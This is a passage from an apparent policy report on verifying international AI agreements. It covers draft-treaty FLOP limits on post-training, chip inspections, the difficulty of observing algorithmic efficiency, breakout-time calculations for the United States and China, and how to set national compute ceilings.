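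The country would not have to write all the software itself. Moonshot released its sandbox system, AgentENV, under a permissive licence in July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The company Prime Intellect has published everything it used to train a 106-billion-parameter model that outperforms many larger ones after large-scale reinforcement learning (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, in *INTELLECT-3*). Outsiders can also retrain very large models. *SLAI T-Rex* reports doing so with V4-Pro on Huawei chips.

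### Better answers without training

A developer can also improve results by using more compute on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer. MiniMax released versions of M1 that can write up to 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the 80,000-token version does better on complex mathematics and programming. Some of that gain comes from further training, because the 40,000-token version is an earlier stage of the same training run.

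Another way around a training cap is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with one answer per problem and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16. Sixteen times the inference compute thus removed 40% of the errors with no further training. Voting doesn't help with problems so hard that the most common answer is usually wrong.

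Repeated attempts are much more powerful when a program can recognise success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. If V4-Pro used 10²³ FLOP only to generate answers, it could make about 20 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. That would almost certainly be enough for a problem it solves once in a million attempts. More attempts would not help with a problem the model cannot solve, and real attempts often repeat the same mistakes.

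Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which the model splits a complex task into parts and runs several agents on them at once.

Extra inference compute has to be spent again on each new problem, whereas training improves every later answer. Relying on inference compute is therefore expensive for a company running a popular chatbot, but much less so for a state that needs only a few successful cyberattacks.

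#### Chips needed to run a large model

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, recommends at least 64 connected accelerators for each deployment of the model. About 18 H100s have enough memory for K3's parameters, so the recommendation is for running it efficiently. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 1,400 GB of the 5,120 GB on 64 H100s, which leaves about 3,700 GB for the texts the model is working on. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 3 GB, so memory would allow some 1,200 agents to work at once, each with a text of that length.

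The 512 chips in the training example could form eight such groups and hold nearly 10,000 agents. In practice the number would be lower, because each agent slows down as more of them share the chips. Needing 64 chips would stop most individuals and small groups from running K3 well, but it would hardly hinder a government.

### How one draft agreement counts post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, so a developer couldn't avoid the stricter limit by calling the work continued pretraining. Scher and colleagues chose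 this approach because nobody can recall open weights that have already been downloaded, but inspectors can still prevent large changes to them.

Runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The table applies these rules to the training described above, assuming each developer started from a model that predated the agreement.

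| Training | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V3 on R1's 800,000 examples | 2 to 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| R1, all post-training | 5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| M1, reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| M1, earlier training on 7.5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| K3, reinforcement learning | 0.85 to 8.5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limit would therefore stop training on the scale of K3's but would allow a repeat of R1's if the inspectors approved it. R1's classification also depends on utilisation. Its chip-hours come to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 1% utilisation, which would need no approval, and to slightly more than 10²³ FLOP at 20%, which would be banned.

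A developer might also split the work across several training runs. Kuaishou trained separate specialists for five kinds of task, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one model. The draft's article on limits applies them to each run and has no rule for adding runs together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series, but only if each run was large enough to need approval.

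A harder problem is that a developer can move most of the computation from training to inference. For one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times, kept only correct answers, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them along with 200,000 other examples. Generating and checking the answers can take any amount of compute, while the fine-tuning stays well below 10²² FLOP. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and explicitly includes repeated self-play. Inspectors could argue that this definition covers generating the answers, but they would first have to recognise that apparently ordinary chatbot use was part of a training run.

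Small hidden clusters are less of a worry for training. The draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared, and at 10% utilisation these would need more than a year to repeat R1's post-training, even if the model fitted in their memory. They could do more with inference, although the draft also requires owners to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory. K3's parameters exceed that limit, but V4-Pro's take up a little over 800 GB at four bits each, so an undeclared cluster could run it.

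The draft would let people run existing models on monitored chips without limit, but would restrict research into better inference methods. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is being used for dangerous work. They warn that if a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference, an agreement would have to control its use as well as further training.

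They thought this was acceptable in August 2025 because existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip software. An agreement signed today would therefore need some control over what the largest existing models do, because their work could reduce the compute needed for a forbidden model.

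## What inspectors who count chips can learn about efficiency

Inspectors can learn how many FLOP a country can deliver by counting its chips and measuring their activity. To work out what those chips could train, they would also have to infer from other evidence how many FLOP the country needs to train a given model.

### What chip inspections observe

The simplest inspections rely on people and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system that governments could start as soon as they agreed to it. Each country reports where its AI chips are, inspectors check the identifiers on a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone removes chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a register of all but the smallest clusters within 120 days, updates every 90 days, and two weeks' notice before chips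 move. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced types, so inspectors could follow each chip from the plant to its data centre.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

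*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an agreement limits only how many chips a country holds, inspectors have to establish that no large cluster is missing from the declarations, but they don't need to know what the chips compute. A limit on training runs also requires evidence of how owners use their chips. Power meters can show how hard the chips are working, and network monitors can show how much data passes between them.

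Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, while chips running a chatbot mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. The slow links might also prevent permitted work with images or video, and the restriction could fail if new training methods needed less traffic.

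Meters can also narrow the uncertainty about utilisation. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which inspectors estimate the total number of operations from power readings and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Suppose the country with 80,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days. Inspectors could work out that the chips performed about 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if they misjudged utilisation, the error would be limited, because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

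### Why efficiency is hard to observe

These measurements don't show how capable the trained model is. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, did better than V3.2 after a smaller main training run, so an inspector with only power readings would have taken it for the weaker model.

Baker and colleagues compared the main resources used in AI by how easily inspectors could account for them. A resource is easier to track if it takes up a lot of space and has few other uses.

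| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |

A training method is information, so it has no physical form and needs no special factory. The main formula of GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, fits on one line. Researchers can test many new methods on a small number of chips. Once a lab knows a method works, it can use that method on every chip it owns without adding anything an inspector could count.

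Inspectors can also use subtraction to work out how much chip use could be hidden, but this doesn't work for methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a country's computing power is finite, so the more of it inspectors account for, the less can remain for hidden work. If they have accounted for 95% of a country's chip-hours, at most 5% could have gone to a secret project. Reading 95% of a lab's research code doesn't put a similar limit on hidden efficiency gains, because the remaining 5% could contain a method that halves the FLOP needed.

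A further difficulty is that a lab could show inspectors its most efficient declared method but couldn't prove that it had no better one. Harack and colleagues note the same problem with AI capabilities. A country can easily prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that it lacks one.

### What outsiders can infer today

Analysts estimate efficiency by comparing a model's benchmark scores with the training FLOP implied by its parameters and tokens. They rely on several public sources, all of which would become less useful if a government ordered its labs to stop publishing.

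| Evidence | What it reveals now | What would remain if publication stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | Methods, training tokens and sometimes chip-hours | Descriptions of older methods |
| Released weights | Parameter counts and model design | Copies of older models |
| Prices | A rough upper limit on the cost of running a model, if the seller isn't losing money | Prices of any models still on sale, which subsidies could distort |
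| Benchmark scores | How capable a model is | Tests of models that outsiders can still use |

The older evidence would soon be out of date. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall three- to fivefold a year, an estimate of that FLOP based on year-old reports would be three to five times too high. If every lab in a country suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a warning sign, but inspectors couldn't work out from it how efficient the labs had become. The labs could also have stopped for commercial reasons, since Alibaba already seems to be moving towards closed releases.

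If a lab withheld only part of the evidence, by offering a model through a paid service but keeping its weights and token count private, outsiders could still measure the model's capability but could only guess its training FLOP. They already face this problem with leading American models, because American labs publish much less than most Chinese ones.

The number of people who worked on a model is easier to find for some labs than for others. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 report, 177 contributors to Qwen3 and 168 authors on the Kimi K2 report. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5 and Google listed 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, but Anthropic and xAI published too little for a count. Lists of authors and contributors would help inspectors decide whom to interview.

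Chinese inspectors would therefore start with less evidence about American efficiency than American inspectors have about Chinese efficiency. American labs also spend far more on experiments, which gives them more chances to find methods unknown to outsiders. An agreement could make the problem worse in both countries if it restricted access to the most capable models to prevent copying, because outside analysts could no longer test them.

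### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues would try to stop efficiency from improving. Their draft agreement restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could work outside monitored sites. An international office would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If the restrictions held, efficiency estimates made at the start of the agreement would stay roughly correct.

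Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and believe that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. There is also a precedent for offering them other work. From 1994, an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

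Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but admit that the agencies could miss a few researchers working with ordinary computers. The scope of the ban would also be hard to define, because a technique developed for a permitted application may work just as well in a general-purpose model.

The draft also forbids publishing prohibited research, so the technical reports that now help outsiders estimate efficiency would become rarer. Labs would have to give the international office access to any supervised research, which would partly make up for the loss, but the office would depend on labs to report their work honestly.

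### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and any of them might contradict a false declaration. An engineer could know, for example, that a model had trained on half as many tokens as the company claimed. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors keep secure. Employees could use these visits to check the declarations about their own work, and a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

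Governments could start collecting evidence from personnel quickly because it needs no new technology. This evidence can reveal that a company has a better method than it declared, and perhaps how much compute the method saves. It is less useful for proving that no such method exists. Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and only a small team may know about an efficiency gain. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to be the main support for an agreement, though useful alongside other checks.

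### Access to training code

If inspectors could run a lab's training code, they could measure its efficiency directly. The draft treaty would require developers to submit all code and data for new training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could use the code to train a few small models, train others with a fixed reference method, and compare how many FLOP each method needed to reach the same loss. Moonshot made a similar comparison between Kimi K3 and K2. The result might not hold for much larger models, because some savings grow with the size of the run.

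Governments would be reluctant to grant this access. Scher and Thiergart expect AI code to be among a government's most sensitive secrets in some of the situations where countries might need such inspections. Measuring efficiency also creates its own problem, because inspectors who saw a better method could take it home, and the inspections could then spread the compute savings they were meant to measure.

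A jointly trusted data centre could reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral site that the countries would build and guard together, where neither could see the other's data. Its computers would run the agreed tests and release only the results. An efficiency result could be a single number, such as 2.5, with no description of the method. The site could also repeat parts of a declared training run to confirm that the code had produced the model.

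Nobody has built such a site, and Harack and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that anyone can make one secure enough. They estimate that a crash programme could make checks politically workable at a few key data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense effort. Even a perfect site could measure only the code that labs brought to it.

### Capability tests

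Tests of declared models would give inspectors a score to compare with the verified FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors test models from the supervised range, partly to track any progress in methods made despite the ban. If this year's models trained with 10²³ FLOP performed as well as last year's models trained with 3 × 10²³, methods would have become about three times as efficient. A series of such tests could reveal a trend even if no single result was precise. But the draft allows only approved techniques in these runs, so the tests would mainly detect gains from better data and more careful tuning.

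Test results also set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a model may have a skill, such as hacking, that the test doesn't bring out. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so inspectors might be unable to verify many important properties even with full access. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used.

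### Safety margins

Negotiators would have to allow for whatever inspectors couldn't find out. Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level they expect to be dangerous with current methods, partly to leave room for better methods. They assume that the number of FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a threefold margin would last one year.

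Progress may not be so steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery would use up a threefold margin at once, possibly without inspectors noticing. Under the draft, the head of the inspecting body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, but only if someone had found evidence of the improvement.

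A margin therefore protects against errors up to a chosen size but doesn't show how large the actual error is. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of compute, because chips and methods keep improving. They think inspections would mainly give countries time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. Limits on chip production, and perhaps on expensive research experiments, could extend that time, but at a high cost.

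### How far the comparison with nuclear inspections holds

Nuclear inspectors who have accounted for a country's uranium and plutonium also know roughly how many bombs it could have made. A better design can reduce the amount needed for each bomb, but only within limits physicists can estimate. By contrast, no known scientific law sets a minimum number of FLOP for a dangerous AI system.

Some arms agreements have covered improvements in the quality of equipment as well as its quantity. The 2015 Iran deal restricted work on more advanced centrifuges, which inspectors could check because a centrifuge is a machine that someone must build and install. The 1991 START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. This helped each side check the performance of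 the other's missiles. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads.

In all these cases, the improvement involved equipment or a test that left physical evidence. Missile launches and large underground explosions are hard to hide, but a lab can test a better training method in an ordinary data centre, where the test may use no more power than any other job. Other agreements left much of the quality problem unsolved. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited the displacement of warships, but navies could still improve ships of the same size. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Harack and colleagues discuss a precedent in which inspectors reliably detected a hidden improvement that left no physical trace.

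Biological weapons are a closer match, because they also depend on knowledge and equipment with many peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, in part because effective inspections could have exposed civilian biotechnology companies' trade secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers could accept this partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power would probably demand much more certainty.

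## How efficiency changes breakout times estimated from chip counts

Inspectors who can count a country's chips but cannot measure its methods can still calculate how much a better method would change its breakout time. Efficiency enters the formula in the same place as the number of chips:

breakout time = FLOP needed with the reference method ÷ (efficiency × chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The following example is only illustrative, since nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take. Suppose it takes 10²⁷ with the reference method. The United States uses one million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation, and China uses an eighth as many, 125,000. With the H100's peak speed rounded to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the American run takes:

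10²⁷ ÷ (1 × 1 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

China needs eight times as long, about 264 days. The table also includes efficiencies of 2.5, the gain Moonshot reports for Kimi K3 over its earlier model, and 5, which is within Azhar and Petrovic's range of 4 to 7.

| Who has the better method | American time (days) | Chinese time (days) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
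| Nobody | 33 | 264 | 231 |
| China only, 2.5 times | 33 | 106 | 73 |
| China only, 5 times | 33 | 53 | 20 |
| Both, 2.5 times | 13 | 106 | 93 |
| Both, 5 times | 7 | 53 | 46 |

China's breakout time doesn't depend on whether American developers also have the method, but if they do, other countries have less time to react to a violation by either side.

### Unknown efficiency and unseen chips

If inspectors correctly count 125,000 chips but the developers' method is twice as efficient as the inspectors assumed, their estimate of the breakout time is as wrong as if they had missed another 125,000 chips. In either case, breakout would take China 132 days when the inspectors expect 264.

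For China's whole stock, efficiency is probably more uncertain than the number of chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies a total of 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.8. The estimate based on CAISI's capability lag puts Chinese efficiency at 1.4 to 3.2 times that of American methods, a factor of 2.3. With a stock of 2 million, the difference between the low and high efficiency figures is equivalent to 3.6 million chips, more than twice Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling.

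*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. They can probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of production, unaccounted for. That many chips in one hidden project would be a serious threat.

Errors in the chip count and the efficiency estimate can also cancel out. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example, who missed 660,000 smuggled chips, judged Chinese labs to be three times as efficient as American ones when they were twice as efficient. The analyst's breakout time is still right, because 3 × 1.34 million chips counted and 2 × 2 million chips used both come to about 4 million. It becomes wrong if inspectors later find the smuggled chips and add them to the count without lowering the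 efficiency estimate, or if the agreement removes the declared chips, because the smuggled ones remain.

The formula leaves out some differences between hidden chips and hidden training methods. A country can use extra chips for experiments or to run copies of the finished system, while a better training method may help with neither. But a method is harder to take away, because researchers would still know it after an inspection, whereas inspectors can confiscate any chips they find.

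### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one successful training run that starts from random parameters and uses a method the developers already know. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps both countries' efficiency at 1.

| Assumption | American time (days) | Chinese time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 33 | 264 |
| The final run is a fifth of all the compute needed | 165 | 1,320 |
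| The run fails halfway and has to start again | 50 | 396 |
| No single run can use more than 500,000 chips | 66 | 264 |
| An existing model saves half the FLOP | 17 | 132 |

Experiments lengthen the breakout time for both countries, but they add far more days for the country with fewer chips. A country can avoid much of this delay by doing its experiments before it breaks the agreement, or by using a method that others have already tested. In a post on covert projects, MIRI's governance team cites early research on how much computing power AI innovations need. Researchers used less computing power than 16 H100s provide to develop about two-thirds of the recent innovations it covers. Many of these methods still need a large test before anyone can rely on them in a large run, so a secret project would avoid only part of the delay.

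A failed run also delays both countries. The United States could protect itself by splitting its chips evenly between two simultaneous runs, which would each take 66 days. China could do the same, but each run would take about a year and a half.

Limits on the speed of a single run mainly slow the country with more chips. A developer has to process batches of text in order, and the chips must exchange data after each batch, so beyond some point extra chips mostly sit idle. The formula implies that, without such a limit, 200 million H100-equivalents could finish the example run in four hours. The table assumes a limit of 500,000, and the United States could use the other half of its chips for experiments.

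A good starting model shortens the breakout time for whichever country has it. Open-weight models help both countries, while unreleased American models help only the United States unless someone steals them. Today's open models wouldn't save much compute, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of the total in the example. The saving would be much larger if an agreement froze development just below the dangerous level.

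Using AI systems for research also shortens breakout time, mostly for the country that has the best models and enough chips to run them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of a pause agreement, assumes that this effect grows as the systems improve. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A country that had stopped near the end would therefore have a much shorter breakout time than an estimate based on steady progress would give.

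Gan also assumes diminishing returns to research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. An eighth of the compute would then slow research by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8. If most of the work in a breakout is research rather than one large run, China's shortage of chips gives other countries much less protection than the simple formula implies. The same assumption makes errors less harmful, since an unseen doubling of chips or efficiency would speed up research by only about 40%.

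### The secret project in Plan A

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long a country would take to reach a given AI capability from different starting points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered one answer in July 2026 in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026), which in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

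In one branch, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world openly holds about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research. The secret project doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044. When a reader asked why it would take more than ten years to do what the open projects could have done in one, an AI Futures researcher replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little.

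The secret project has 500,000 chips, one two-hundredth of the number doing open research. If progress were proportional to compute, it would need 200 years to match one year of the open projects' work. With Gan's diminishing returns it would need about 14, which is close to the scenario's timetable, although the AI Futures Project used its own model. The project may therefore need more than a decade if it has to discover how to build a system of the example's size, but if it already has a working method, the same chips could finish the run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 66 days. Its breakout time depends heavily on how much it can learn from others.

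The size of such a project is also very uncertain. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that China could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, or a million of the 200 million chips. That is twice as many as in the scenario's branch. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1.4%. MIRI's team, writing about an earlier agreement and a much smaller world stock of chips, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. With the reference method, the example run would take nine years at the bottom of MIRI's range and 66 days at the top. For a secret project, the number of unseen chips is therefore more uncertain than efficiency. Efficiency matters more when a country openly breaks the agreement and uses chips that inspectors have already counted.

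#### How much leaks

Plan A expects secret projects to learn a lot from open ones. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, another supplement to the plan, compares three arrangements. Under total research transparency, which the plan favors, developers publish nearly all their code and methods but keep model weights and much of the training data secure. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside guarded sites, and the public sees only redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay inside and can send almost nothing out.

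The paper's guesses of how much progress in methods would leak under each arrangement are very rough. The last two columns of the table assume that open developers' methods become ten times as efficient and that a secret project would otherwise have needed two years.

| Arrangement | Progress in methods that leaks | Secret project's efficiency gain | Its new breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7-fold | 5 months |
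| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0-fold | 8 months |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4-fold | 17 months |

Leakage is a share of progress on a logarithmic scale, so 67% leakage of a tenfold efficiency gain is a gain of 10^0.67, or about 4.7 times.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also allows for leaked weights. It assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data, that the other half comes from training compute, and that 10% of weights leak under total transparency. On those assumptions, a secret project could use about 38% of total progress under total transparency, and 24% and 7% under the two stricter arrangements.

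Methods leak more easily than chips, so Plan A would get most further progress from larger training runs and slow the search for better methods. It accepts the leaks on the view that governments can guard chips and that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. The *Five counterintuitive insights* post puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement at around 20%.

Under this approach, if the agreement collapsed, every country that controls the extra chips could move faster, because those chips are in the denominator of the breakout formula. Plan A would place new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could defend its own centres from the other, so both would be expected to destroy them if the deal broke down.

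Replying to the plan's announcement, one critic objected that researchers might publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of past progress in methods depended on large amounts of compute, close to the share Gundlach and colleagues found. But a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do training runs far larger than any known Chinese one, so it would still get most of the benefit of methods that need large amounts of compute.

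Even ordinary progress could shorten breakout times if it leaked all at once. RAND warns that theft or leakage of methods could save an adversary years of work. In the first example, if methods improve threefold a year and China obtained some that were two years ahead of its own, its breakout time would fall ninefold, from 264 days to 29.

### Setting a target for breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 would base its limit on breakout time, as negotiators did for Iran. Countries could keep AI systems only up to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach grave danger. The proposal defines that danger as AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

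Under this proposal, negotiators could trade the quality of permitted models against the number of chips. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone leaked a more efficient method, the supervising authority could order the destruction of the most capable permitted models. It could not undo earlier open-weight releases, so everyone could start from at least the best of those models.

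The September proposal calls for a three-year target because a breakout time estimated at three years might really be one. That margin covers a threefold error in effective compute, which is about as large as the highest estimate of Chinese efficiency based on CAISI's lag. It leaves almost nothing for missed chips or future progress, and at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, it would last only a year. Restrictions on research could make it last longer. MIRI's team guesses that progress in methods would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, and the margin would then last three years. The proposal also says that AI able to improve itself is only one or two years away, so meeting the target would mean destroying some existing models. It suggests GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable systems.

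Gan shows how a safe interval can shrink even when nobody breaks the agreement. In the model's main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops and needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so after two years a follower that broke the agreement would catch up in 5.7 months.

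A shorter interval requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, which is still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when an agreement would fail.

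Freezing the number of chips would not necessarily stop this decline. In the breakout formula, making methods four times as efficient each year has the same effect as doubling the number of chips every six months. Gan also calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An efficiency advantage large enough to fully make up for the follower's shortage of chips would have a similar effect.

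### When efficiency would reverse the ranking

At equal utilisation, an eightfold American advantage in chips outweighs China's estimated efficiency advantage. If Chinese labs are 1.4 to 3.2 times as efficient as American ones, the United States would still be 2.5 to 5.7 times as fast. Even the highest estimate based on Raschka's three-month lag, 7.9 times, would only bring China about level. The gap in chips may also grow. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing capacity produced in 2026 as China.

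The ranking could change more easily under an agreement that brought the two countries' chip holdings closer together. If the United States kept only twice as many chips as China, a 2.5-fold Chinese efficiency advantage would let China finish in 80% of the American time. China could also finish first without any cuts if its government could pool all its chips while Washington could take over only a quarter of those that American companies own. In the first example, the United States would then need 132 days and China 106. A limit of 500,000 chips per run would also reverse the order if China alone had a fivefold efficiency advantage. The United States would need 66 days and China 53.

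These cases matter for agreements that monitor one country more closely. Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement under which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and inspectors mostly watch American projects because China has so little compute. Even if China held all the other chips, the United States would have four times as many. The arrangement could therefore still work if Chinese labs were 2.5 times as efficient as American ones, but not if they were 5 times as efficient.

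For most agreements, the ranking matters less than whether other countries have time to respond. Suppose they need 90 days to detect and stop a violation. The reference method gives China a breakout time of 264 days, which leaves 174 to spare. At 2.5 times the efficiency, only 16 days remain, and at five times, China finishes 37 days before anyone can stop it. The United States ranks first in all three cases, and its breakout time of 33 days is too short even under the reference method.

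## Setting national compute ceilings when efficiency differs and changes

Negotiators can lengthen breakout times by limiting how many chips each country keeps or how large a training run it may carry out. Either limit has to allow for differences in efficiency between countries when the agreement starts. It also has to allow for later improvements in methods, which can make a ceiling that worked at first fail within a few years.

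### Equal ceilings and fixed ratios

Negotiators could give each country the same number of chips, fix a ratio between their holdings, or give fewer chips to the country with better methods. The table compares these options using the earlier example, in which a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP with the reference method. The United States uses that method and keeps 80,000 H100-equivalents, so its breakout time is 12 months under every option. The last three columns show China's breakout time in months.

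| Ceiling | Chinese chips | Equally efficient | Twice as efficient | Three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80,000 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Eight to one | 10,000 | 96 | 48 | 32 |
| Adjusted for an estimated twofold advantage | 40,000 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

Equal ceilings are simple and look fair, but a more efficient country can train a better model within the same limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would apply one cap to AI development everywhere. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also sets the same training limits for every country.

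Equal limits on chips would also be hard to negotiate. A common ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up about seven-eighths of its chips, while one at the American level would let China have seven or eight times as many as it has now.

A fixed ratio would preserve the American lead and leave more room for error in judging Chinese methods. In the table, China still needs 32 months even if its labs are three times as efficient. But China would have to accept a permanently smaller stock of compute. Japan accepted a similar limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

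### Moolenaar's ten-to-one ratio

One American proposal for a fixed ratio counts only hardware. In a letter of 25 August 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Representative John Moolenaar, asked the Commerce Department to keep China's total computing power at or below 10% of America's. The department would add up the chips China makes and those sold to it, then grant or refuse export licences according to their effect on the total. American companies could sell China only chips at most slightly better than the best it makes in commercial quantities.

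Whether this rule would allow any sales depends on whose estimate the department used. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to one, so China could be just above or just below the limit. By Epoch AI's ratios of seven or eight to one, China is already over the limit. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone ranged from 200,000 chips, the Trump administration's figure, to about 800,000.

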